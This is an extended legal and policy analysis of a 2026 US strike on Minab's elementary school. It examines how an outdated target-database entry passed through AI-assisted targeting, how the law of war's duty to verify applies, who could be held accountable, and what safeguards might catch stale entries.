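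What a commander knew or ought to have known also matters. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war) argues that a reasonable targeting decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an intelligence assessment. An officer who doesn't know that a site's label comes from a 2013 image cannot fairly evaluate that label. If the software could have displayed the date, not knowing it is a weak excuse, though perhaps a better one for the user than for whoever approved the display.

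The duty to verify applies less clearly to the people who keep the records. Article 57 imposes it on those who plan or decide on an attack, and a DIA analyst who left an entry unchanged in 2019 was arguably doing neither. The duty of constant care is broader because it applies to military operations as a whole. Lubin's *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (2022) discusses a duty of intelligence agencies to supply sound and comprehensive information. If states accepted such a duty, neglecting a database could breach it even before anyone used the database to plan a strike. In any case, a state is responsible for the conduct of all its organs, so the United States could not avoid responsibility for a breach by showing that the mistake began in a different agency from the one that approved the strike.

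The duty of constant care may sometimes favour using more AI. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, refers to his earlier argument that this duty includes efforts to give planners more information with technology such as AI. On that view, a military that owns software that can compare old and new satellite images, but never runs it on its target list, could have trouble claiming that it did everything feasible. The argument has limits, because a tool that wrongly flags half the list would take up analysts' time. But as the software becomes cheaper and more reliable, the reasons for not running it weaken.

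### The legal dispute over Minab

Orenstein separates two possible violations. The first is a breach of the principle of distinction, which forbids directing attacks at civilian objects. The school was a civilian object, so on its face the strike violated that rule, though the United States qualifies the rule by accepting a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. The second is the failure to verify the target, which would be a breach in its own right. In Orenstein's view, a sincere but negligent belief may reduce a person's culpability but does not make the strike lawful.

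Some lawyers doubt that an honest mistake in choosing a target is unlawful at all. Kumar mentions Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer, as generally sceptical on this point. But Cox disagrees with Orenstein less than it seems, because the US approach also requires the belief to be reasonable, and it is hard to call a belief reasonable if it wasn't checked recently and checking was easy. More than 100 US-based experts in international law, including the former State Department legal adviser Harold Koh, concluded on 2 April that the strike probably violated the law of war. Amnesty International also saw signs of a failure to take feasible precautions in *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*.

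All these assessments predate CNN's July report that commanders had bypassed alerts about old data. Orenstein described a systemic failure in which nobody in the approval process appeared to have known about the school, and wrote that evidence that commanders had been specifically warned would matter for their personal liability. Woodcock and Dorsey, writing in July, were much harsher, arguing that relying on information known to be outdated is "arguably not a genuine accident, but reckless disregard towards civilian harm".

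Woodcock and Dorsey based this partly on the former DIA analyst in the Sky documentary, who said that colleagues had routinely warned senior staff that records had gone unreviewed for years, and that the agency's leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. If this is true, the risk was foreseeable and the agency had accepted it. But this is one former employee's account, and knowing that some entries in a very large database must be wrong is different from knowing that this one was.

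The same distinction applies to the bypassed alerts. They reportedly did not mention a school, so they were probably not the specific warning that Orenstein had in mind. But even a general warning matters for the duty to verify. The alerts were meant to prompt the check that Article 57 requires, and a commander who overrides them can no longer claim to have had no reason to check.

The Pentagon has not released the facts that determine how much the alerts count against the commanders. The assessments in this table are inferences from the rules above, not findings by a court or inquiry.

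| If it turns out that ... | The duty to verify | The claim of reasonable reliance |
|---|---|---|
| No alert reached the approving officers | Probably still breached, because recent images and the school's website were available | Fairly strong for those officers, weaker for the people who ran the system |
| Officers saw alerts on many entries and could have postponed the fixed sites | Breached, unless delay carried a serious military cost | Weak |
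| Officers saw alerts, but this site posed an immediate threat | Depends on what they could check in the time left | Stronger |
| Someone told them that the building was now a school | Breached if they did not check, and once it was apparent that the report was right, they had to cancel | None |

The second case seems closest to what CNN's sources described. Lack of time does limit what is feasible, but the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and planners had been preparing before then. A commander could reply that postponing strikes would have lost the advantage of surprise and let Iranian forces disperse. That argument is less convincing for a building, which cannot move, than for a launcher, although the people and equipment in a real naval barracks could disperse.

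It is also unclear whether anyone could have called off the missiles that followed the first. According to Orenstein, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the second missile then hit that room. This implies a gap of at least some minutes, in which someone might have learned of the mistake and stopped the attack. But the father waiting outside heard the later blasts within seconds of the first. If he is right, nobody had time to reassess the attack after the first impact, and the duty to cancel could have helped only before the missiles were close. Newer Tomahawks can receive a new target in flight, so a strike can sometimes be called off after launch, but only if someone realises that the building is a school.

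In November 2026, when the UN mission's findings and the reports of bypassed alerts were available, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the evidence showed a violation. Like Orenstein, Amann and Dannenbaum treated accountability separately, and they took it up the next day in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. This separation is useful because a state can break the rule on precautions without any individual having committed a crime. The UN mission went further and concluded that the United States had committed war crimes. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) comments that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

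Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, cautions that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack that kills civilians. In the Minab case, for example, images of the school can establish that the label was wrong, but not whether anyone reasonably believed it. The main legal test concerns what officers knew and could have checked, and almost all the evidence on that is classified.

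### From human control to human review

Many people respond to such cases by demanding that a human make the decision. The best-known version of this demand, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The British advocacy group Article 36 put the phrase forward in 2013, and diplomats took it up when talks on such weapons began in Geneva the following year. The group included the word "meaningful" because it did not think that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to is really in control. "Meaningful human review" applies the same idea to software that only makes recommendations, and requires a reviewer with the time, information and authority to reject them.

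The United States has preferred the word "judgment" to "control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have argued that "control" is the wrong test, because a person can carefully decide to use a weapon that then operates by itself, and can also steer a weapon by hand towards the wrong target.

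Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if no operator chooses its targets after activation. The directive is meant to prevent weapons from attacking things that nobody intended to attack. Most new autonomous weapons therefore need realistic testing, and senior officials must approve them before development and again before fielding. The Maven Smart System does not fit the definition because a person chooses the target and orders the strike. A program that recommends a thousand buildings a day can thus be fielded without the special approval that a loitering drone might need.

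This was a sensible boundary in 2012, when the main fear was a machine that opened fire by itself. It is less sensible if staff approve most of what the software recommends. But extending the directive to Maven would not necessarily have helped at Minab. The directive mainly requires human judgement over the use of force, and several people exercised some judgement over that strike. It does not specify what an operator must know about a target's history before selecting it.

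### What governments and the Red Cross have proposed

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that decision-support systems should aid human judgement, not replace it, and has warned that their speed can leave people too little time to check the output. Its most concrete proposals, from 2021, concern autonomous weapons. They include banning weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting where, for how long and against what kinds of targets the rest can be used.

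Governments have also concentrated on weapons. In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the news agency AFP described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. A review conference followed in Geneva in November under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Countries there agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

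The commitment weakened during the talks. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but decisions required consensus, so any state could block them. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Early on Saturday the majority offered to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". The states then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose contents and legal status remain open. Løvold openly favours binding rules, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from the United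 States and Russia.

After the conference the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that militaries were already using autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting remain legally separate, although campaigners have reason to connect them because the same companies and models often serve both. Even the strongest mandate proposed in Geneva was for a protocol on autonomous weapons, and such a protocol would normally exclude software whose recommendations a person has to approve.

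A wider UN process includes decision support. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the military domain that encourages discussion among governments, companies, researchers and civil society but sets no conditions for approving a target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called the resolution a step in the right direction and expected a three-day meeting in June 2026 to allow an informal exchange of views. It considered a binding framework unlikely in the near future and suggested that militaries write their own rules, since they have an interest in not hitting the wrong places.

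Voluntary declarations have come closest to addressing the subject. In 2023, the United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that expressly includes decision-support systems. States that endorse it commit to training users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on military AI that affirm human responsibility, but the United States and China did not.

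### Would set conditions help?

*AI, international law, and the Minab test* notes that no legal rule specifically governs whether militaries may use AI for strikes, but that the general law of war applies. Those who think this is enough can argue that Article 57 already required a check at Minab, whatever tools the staff were using. If CNN's sources are right, the system even prompted commanders to carry it out. A new rule would not have made them willing to wait. The flexible word "feasible" also has advantages over a fixed minimum review time. A crew facing an incoming ballistic missile could not spend ten minutes reviewing each target, while a building that nobody has examined in ten years needs far more than that.

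Speed can protect people, too. If a force takes an extra hour to approve a strike on a missile launcher, the missile may hit a city first. Admiral Cooper of US Central Command has said that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A state that accepts strict limits may also worry that its opponents will ignore them. These are serious objections to rules that treat every target alike. They are weak objections to reviewing planned strikes on fixed sites, and review requirements could exempt missile defence and other urgent cases.

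The first argument for set conditions is that reasonableness is a vague standard. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that if rapid, automated targeting becomes normal, commanders and lawyers will judge what is feasible by that pace, and will think it reasonable to skip checks that the software leaves no time for. A minimum standard would be harder to weaken in this way and easier to enforce. An inspector can establish whether a folder contained an image less than a month old, while an argument about whether an officer acted reasonably may go on for years.

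Gbele takes a position between the two. She argues that the legal threshold stays the same, but that verifying a target now includes assessing the AI system that processed the intelligence. Having a person present does not satisfy the duty if unreliable software has filtered everything that person sees. This view requires no new treaty, only agreement on what the existing rule means, but states that dislike the interpretation can reject it. An officer with a thousand recommendations to review also cannot audit the software, so in practice the duty would have to fall on the organisation that chose and tested it.

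A condition about the reviewer alone would do little for the school, because an officer could spend the required minutes reading a folder that only repeated the old label. The proposals differ a good deal in whether they go further back than the officer's screen:

| Standard | Binding? | What it covers | The data behind a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Yes, as custom | Every attack | Yes, in so far as checking it is feasible |
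| Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Not the history of a target that a person selects |
| The Geneva mandate of November 2026 | No settled status | Autonomous weapons | Nothing agreed |
| The US-led declaration of 2023 | No | Military AI, including decision support | Data sources used in developing the software |
| Gbele's reading of Article 57 | Only if states accept it | Targeting with AI support | Yes, both the intelligence and the system |

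States that endorse the 2023 declaration agree to let their own defence personnel audit the data sources and documentation behind their military AI. Such an audit could cover the training labels in a system like Lavender, because developers use them to build it. It is doubtful that an audit would cover the Minab entry, because the military did not need that entry to develop Maven. The entry was one of many records that the finished software read, and auditors could approve the program's design and training data without opening that record. Of the standards in the table, only Article 57 clearly requires an officer to question such a record, and it lets the officer decide how.

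## Who can be held responsible when the list was wrong?

An army can break the duty to verify its targets without any of its members committing a crime. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that only some violations of the law of war are war crimes. A state answers for the violation itself, usually by paying compensation. A person goes to prison only for a war crime or an offence under national law. Both normally depend on what that person knew or ought to have known, and people who act on a wrong target list usually believe it is correct.

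### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. A mistake of fact excuses the accused if it left them without the state of mind the crime requires. In the invented harbour compound, an officer who orders a strike on the third building, believing it is a barracks, intends to hit that building but not to hit a clinic, and so lacks the required intent.

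The mistake does not have to be reasonable to have this effect. An officer who accepted an entry that was fifteen years old out of laziness still believed it. Reasonableness matters as evidence, because the more obvious the error, the less likely a court is to accept that the officer was really mistaken.

The law is less clear when the officer had doubts. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without justification, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for its gravest violations, and in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in a case about the siege of Sarajevo, that the word covers recklessness but not negligence. ICC judges have generally read the Rome Statute more narrowly and required the accused to know that the result would follow in the ordinary course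 of events. A reckless strike could therefore be a war crime by the tribunal's standard but not one the ICC could punish.

In an April letter published by Just Security, US-based law experts said that the Minab strike could be a war crime if evidence showed that those responsible were reckless. The alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed make recklessness easier to argue, although the alerts did not identify which entries were wrong.

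A commander who approves 1,000 old entries, knowing that about 2 percent of such entries are wrong, can be almost certain that some strikes will hit the wrong places, but cannot know which ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that the list has none is about one in 600 million. A prosecutor could call this recklessness, or even knowledge. The defence would reply that every large air campaign involves the same near-certainty, and that the law does not treat all air commanders as criminals. No court appears to have decided the point. The prosecutor could probably best respond that recklessness depends on whether the risk was justified, and that a risk to a fixed building is hard to justify when a few days of checking would have removed the risk.

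If a colleague warns an officer that a building on the target list is now a clinic, and the officer believes it and attacks anyway, the attack on a civilian object is intentional. If the officer sincerely thinks the colleague is wrong, the mistake can still be a defence, but a court would want to know why the officer dismissed the warning. Many legal systems also treat people as knowing a fact if they suspected it and avoided confirming it, for example by leaving a photograph unopened.

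The US military has tended to require intent before calling an attack a war crime. After the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, US Central Command concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of war and the rules of engagement, but that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had known they were striking a hospital.

US military law offers a charge that is easier to prove. Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), calls Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers dereliction of duty, "a more realistic vehicle for individual accountability" than the Rome Statute. A prosecutor would have to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and culpably neglected it, but not that they intended to strike a school. Dereliction is a far less serious offence than a war crime, and a conviction would be for neglecting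 a duty rather than for the deaths.

### The analyst and the database agency

International courts can try people who never fired a weapon. The statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal, as quoted in ICTY's *Individual Criminal Responsibility*, covers anyone who "planned, instigated, ordered, committed or otherwise aided and abetted" a crime. But an analyst who helps with a crime is liable only if they knew about it. The analysts who left the Minab entry unchanged in 2019 could not have known that someone would use it to plan an attack in 2026.

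A conviction for dereliction of duty would require a clear duty to recheck that entry by a certain date, and proof that the analyst neglected it despite having time. If managers had told the analyst to work on Chinese missiles instead, the analyst was following instructions. Many intelligence analysts are civilians, whom US military courts can try only in limited circumstances, so the most likely penalty is a reprimand or dismissal. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees.

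Punishing analysts can also make lists worse. The analyst who reportedly noticed changes at Minab left a record of them. If that analyst is punished for not pressing the matter, while colleagues who never looked and so left no record are not, other analysts will have a reason not to write down what they notice.

An investigator who wanted to blame the Defense Intelligence Agency, which reportedly supplied the outdated data, would first have to establish that the agency was responsible for the entry, rather than Central Command's intelligence staff. The investigator would then need the rules on rechecking, the dates of past checks, and evidence of what the agency's leaders knew about the backlog. The ICC could not try the agency, because it tries only individuals. The agency answers instead to the defense secretary, its inspector general and Congress, which can change its leaders or its budget.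 Its leaders could reply, perhaps with some truth, that the Pentagon set their priorities and Congress set their funding.

### The approving commander and senior leaders

The officer who approved the school as a target had the clearest legal duty to verify it. To bring a case, prosecutors would need the officer's name, which is not public. They would also need the target folder as it looked on the day, any alert that appeared with it, and evidence that the officer could have postponed the strike. An officer who saw an alert and had authority to wait is in a much worse legal position than one who received a summary with no warnings and an order to have the list ready by morning. In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, asks whether a "mistake" would rule out criminal responsibility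 for commanders. A genuine mistake would usually rule out responsibility for the intentional war crime, but not for dereliction, because that charge concerns a culpable failure to check.

Senior leaders can be held responsible for crimes that others committed. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is liable if forces under their control committed crimes and the commander knew or should have known about them but failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute sets a higher threshold for holding civilian superiors liable, such as a defence secretary, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

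The doctrine of command responsibility fits errors in target lists poorly, because it normally requires a crime by a subordinate. If every officer below a general made an honest mistake, the general had no crime to prevent, even if the general's own orders made the mistakes likely. Lawyers also disagree about the standard of fault. *New Court, Same Division*, a study of the ICC's case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, found that the judges were still divided on basic parts of the doctrine. The court convicted Bemba in 2016, and its appeals chamber acquitted him in 2018.

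National inquiries can set an even higher standard for holding commanders responsible. Australia's Brereton Report found credible information that Australian soldiers had committed numerous war crimes, but stated that no commander above patrol level should bear criminal responsibility. O'Sullivan (2024), in *Command Responsibility in the Brereton Report*, accepts that this standard has some legal basis, because international law contains such a wide range of standards, but argues that it is not the best one. The killings in that report were deliberate, and commanders would have an easier defence if their subordinates had only trusted an outdated database.

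A prosecutor could instead examine the leaders' own decisions. At Minab, leaders reportedly pressed junior officers for targets and cut the staff who worked on civilian harm. An article in Lawfare, a US site on national security law, argues that failing to keep no-strike lists updated could violate the law of war, and that anyone reckless enough could be guilty of a war crime. It adds that the Pentagon's investigators should consider whether Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts played a part. But cutting an office's staff is not a crime, and a prosecutor would have to show that the missing staff would have found this school. Voters and Congress can judge the cuts without that proof.

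### The software company

A fault in Maven would be a strong basis for blaming Palantir, which built it, only if the fault contributed to the strike. For example, the display might have hidden the age of an entry, or a transfer between systems might have dropped an alert. If Maven showed the record and its alert correctly, Palantir could say that its customer supplied the wrong data and ignored the warning. What Maven showed beside the school's entry is not public, and it is unclear who chose the criteria Maven used to rank targets. If the military chose them, Palantir's share of the blame is smaller.

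Victims of a strike caused by an error in a target list would struggle to sue in the United States. The families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992. It held that US law bars suits over the military's combat activities, and it applied the same reasoning to the contractors. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a plaintiff would need classified records to show what the software did.

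The ICC cannot try companies, but it can try their employees. An employee would have to have knowingly helped with a crime, and supplying a general targeting platform is weak evidence of that. The evidence would be stronger against an engineer who learned that a military was using the software on people it knew to be civilians and kept adjusting it for that purpose. For Lavender, there may be no outside company to blame, because Unit 8200 reportedly developed the system itself. Whoever decided to use civil defence workers as training examples would then have been a member of the military or another state employee.

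### The state

State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and intelligence agencies, even when their members disobey orders. If the combined conduct of its organs broke an international rule, such as the duty to take feasible steps to verify targets, the state is responsible, and nobody has to identify the officer who approved the target or prove what that officer was thinking.

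States still argue about fault, because some rules depend on what was reasonable. The United States could claim that its forces did everything feasible at Minab, so there was no breach. One officer's good faith would not settle that claim, because it would concern the whole system, including how the military maintained its databases.

The usual obstacle is the lack of a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, and in 1996 the two governments settled, with $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims. Iran had relied partly on a 1955 friendship treaty, which the United States has since ended. The other treaties it relied on concerned civil aviation, so they would not cover a strike on a school.

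Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so the court could hear a case about Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the matter, and the United States could veto a referral. By contrast, ICC judges decided in 2021 that the court's jurisdiction extends to Gaza because Palestine is a member, though Israel disputes this.

### What the UN mission found

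On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in the city of Lamerd. ICC judges may issue an arrest warrant on that standard, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission's findings are not binding, though Keaten notes that international courts could eventually use them. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

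The mission named the crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. (EconoTimes quotes a different crime, "making a civilian object the object of an attack", but the UN's own statement refers to indiscriminate attacks.) The choice is surprising because the mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", and an indiscriminate attack is usually one that is not, or cannot be, aimed at a specific military objective.

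Rona writes in his September article that the mission traced the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target. On this reasoning, an attack can be indiscriminate even if it accurately hits the intended building, because an attacker who has not properly established what the building is has not aimed at a military objective. There is then no need to prove that anyone knew about the school. But this reasoning stretches the ordinary meaning of "indiscriminate", and the Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, although the Red Cross treats it as one under customary law.

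The evidence of recklessness is also indirect. The mission interviewed 73 witnesses and used satellite images, videos and expert advice, but for a report mainly about the Iranian government's killing and torture of protesters. It had no access to Iran, and the US government did not answer its requests in June for information and meetings. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the findings captured only part of the violations and that "further investigation is needed", according to the transcript in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The mission could establish that the school was "clearly identifiable" from outside, but recklessness depends on what US officers knew. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, also says the investigators found recklessness before the strikes. If CNN's account of the bypassed alerts is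 right, it supports the mission's finding where the mission's own evidence seems weakest, on what US officers knew.

The mission called on the United States to compensate the victims in full. It also asked all parties to ensure that allegations are "independently investigated and those responsible held to account", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The State Department did not immediately comment, and Central Command has denied responsibility for the strike on Lamerd.

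US statements about the Minab strike have been inconsistent. Rona wrote in March that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Weeks later Trump said, "I don't think it was us," and in July the Associated Press reported that his administration had yet to accept blame directly.

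### The withheld inquiry

Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) called for a criminal investigation a week after the strike. The Pentagon opened an administrative investigation, known as a 15-6, which can lead to disciplinary sanctions. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* warned at the outset that individuals might not face any. The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general, not publicly named, from outside Central Command. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since.

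According to Cohen, the military had finished the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, and these already indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third stage would have been an in-depth review by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which nobody had ordered by early July. One unnamed source said that this review could have taken place alongside the inquiry and that investigators could have used it as evidence, though it would not have determined who was at fault. A US official disagreed, saying that the inquiry had to come from a body with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike.

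The official has a point, since in a third-stage review the agency would have been examining an error that may have started in its own database. But that is a reason to give the review to someone else or have outsiders check it. It does not explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see the inquiry's interview findings while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Cohen's anonymous sources suspected a political motive. In 2025 a third-stage review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. The political motive is the sources' interpretation.

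Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that about two dozen Democratic senators had written that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting". The Republican senator Mike Rounds said that Congress had received too little information and that he expected a full report. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked him for a release date by the 26th. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to the summary in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

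A month after the elections, the Pentagon still appears not to have published it. There is also no public record of discipline, payments to the families or a lawsuit over the strike. In earlier cases the United States was usually quicker to admit the error, and sometimes paid or punished someone:

| Strike | Payments | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | $61.8 million to Iranian families, eight years later | None |
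| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | $4.5 million to victims and families; $28 million for the building | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six employees |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Condolence payments | Administrative measures against 16 service members |
| Car in Kabul, 2021 | The Pentagon offered condolence payments | None |
| Minab school, 2026 | None made public | None made public |

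None of these cases led to a criminal conviction, even though they are the famous ones and attracted the most pressure. The journalist Azmat Khan, who later co-wrote *Mistakes in War* with the law professor Oona Hathaway, obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air wars in the Middle East. None contained a finding of wrongdoing or a record of disciplinary action.

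Israel's best-known inquiry into a mistaken strike in Gaza concerned information that did not reach the people who needed it. In April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers from the aid group World Central Kitchen, whose convoy had coordinated its route with the military. Within days the military announced that it had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders. The victims included foreign citizens, and their governments demanded an explanation. No comparable inquiry into the names Lavender marked appears to be public. The Israeli military denies that Lavender identified targets, so it has not acknowledged any errors in those names to investigate.

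### Does AI create a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers cannot fully predict what it will do and its users cannot fully control it, so it may be unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Critics reply that people design, buy and use these machines, and that large organisations and secrecy make it hard to find someone to blame.

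The Minab case supports the critics, because people had reportedly failed to correct the school's label and no machine did anything unpredictable to it. The public cannot tell who was responsible because the Pentagon has not released the names of those involved, the target folder or the inquiry. Work was divided in a similar way before the Belgrade bombing, which did not involve AI, but the CIA's director described the errors to Congress within three months and the agency later punished people for them.

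Lavender is closer to what Matthias had in mind. If the system gave a rescue worker a high score because of patterns in thousands of other people's phone use, perhaps nobody intended or foresaw that result, and the officer who saw the name could not have explained it. But people still made the most important decisions when they chose the training examples, set the threshold, and allowed officers to adopt the lists after a check of a few hundred names. They could foresee that the system would mark some civilians, though not which ones, because they had found errors in 10 percent of their own sample.

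Even if every file were opened, some of these cases would not end in a conviction. The Pentagon admitted its error less than a month after the Kabul strike, but it punished nobody. Convictions are difficult partly because criminal law requires one person with a guilty mind. If the analyst who knows that a building is a school is not the general who can order the strike, there may be no such person, whether or not software was involved.

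AI can make this worse by giving more people a plausible excuse. An officer can say that the military had approved the system and that its recommendation looked sound, which makes it easier to believe the mistake was honest. The developers can say that an officer made the final decision. Orenstein raised the possibility that AI tools had ended up "laundering a decade-old misclassification into an approved strike package", and insisted that a human must remain accountable at the point of approval. That would at least identify someone to hold responsible. But if the officer had 20 seconds and a summary that showed no problems, blaming the officer would protect the people who set the pace and designed the summary.

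Software could also make responsibility easier to trace than it was in Belgrade, where investigators had to reconstruct meetings and telephone calls from participants' memories. A targeting system can record who opened an entry, how long the page stayed open, which alerts appeared and who overrode them. Investigators could then distinguish an officer who never received an alert from one who dismissed it in two seconds. In another case, the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes, which suggests that it either does not keep such logs or cannot readily search them.

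## What would catch a wrong entry before a strike?

Since the Minab strike, US Central Command has started using more AI to check its targets. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the Maven Smart System. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has also added more public sources to its targeting process and tightened the review of planned targets before a strike.

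These changes address a real weakness, since the evidence about the school was public and nobody preparing the strike seems to have looked for it. But there appear to be no published figures on how many wrong entries the new checks find or miss.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. Suppose that, in the invented harbour compound, Maven finds a web page for the clinic and flags the third building, and an officer takes the building off the target list. The database, which supplies hundreds of other tools, would still list it as a barracks. The correction would be in only one system, much like the analyst's remark about Minab in 2019. Another command, or the same one drawing up a new list next year, may start again from the old label. If the error has a 90 percent chance of being caught each time a list is drawn up, it has a 41 percent chance of getting through at least once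 in five lists.

Letting Maven edit the database itself would be risky, because a mistake by the software would spread at once to every tool that uses it, and an enemy could try to get a missile depot deleted by putting up a web page that describes it as a school. It would be safer for each flag that an analyst confirms to open a correction request. The office that owns the entry would have to answer within a few days, and every tool would show the entry as disputed until then. The office would also need staff with time to answer these requests. It is not publicly known whether Maven does anything like this.

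### Making old entries harder to use

Target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. An expiry date on each entry would stop planners from putting a site with expired data on a strike list until someone had rechecked it. An expiry date is stricter than the alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Iran war, because an alert lets the user carry on.

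How long an entry should stay valid without a recheck depends on how quickly places change. If 1 percent of sites change their use each year, an entry has about a 5 percent chance of being wrong five years after a correct check. After 13 years, the time between the 2013 images of the Minab compound and the strike, the chance is about 12 percent. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reportedly required analysts to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but missing the deadline seems to have had no effect on an entry.

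The analyst time needed depends mostly on where the rule applies. At half an hour per entry, rechecking 200,000 sites every year would occupy about 60 analysts full time, while rechecking the 1,000 sites on a list would take 500 hours. Applying the expiry date when planners nominate a site would therefore take far less time, but the work would come just before a war, when analysts are busiest. Planners could do some of it earlier by starting with the fixed sites already in their standing war plans.

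Reviewers could still renew an entry without checking it properly, as they may have done with the Minab building. A renewal should require evidence newer than the last check, such as a recent image and a search of public sources. Commanders would also need a way to override the block in an emergency, but if they could override it for a whole list at once, the block would be no better than an alert. Requiring them to sign for each entry and give a reason would make it harder to rush and would show investigators who approved each override, though it would not stop a commander who was determined to go ahead.

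Showing each label's date and source beside the recommendation takes much less work. For the third building, the screen might read "barracks; one photograph, 2014; not observed since". The date must show when the building was observed, not when the entry was last edited. Experiments on other tasks suggest that a persuasive explanation can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, but a bare date contains no argument that could persuade them. Nobody appears to have tested this with targeting staff.

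Warnings about an entry's age also become less useful as more entries carry them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong and 700 carry a warning, including all 20. An entry with a warning then has a 2.9 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 2 percent for the whole list, and a busy officer will soon ignore the warnings. If a warning appeared on only 50 entries, 15 of them wrong, it would be right 30 percent of the time. The software has to find something odd about the site itself, such as a new public entrance, to be that accurate.

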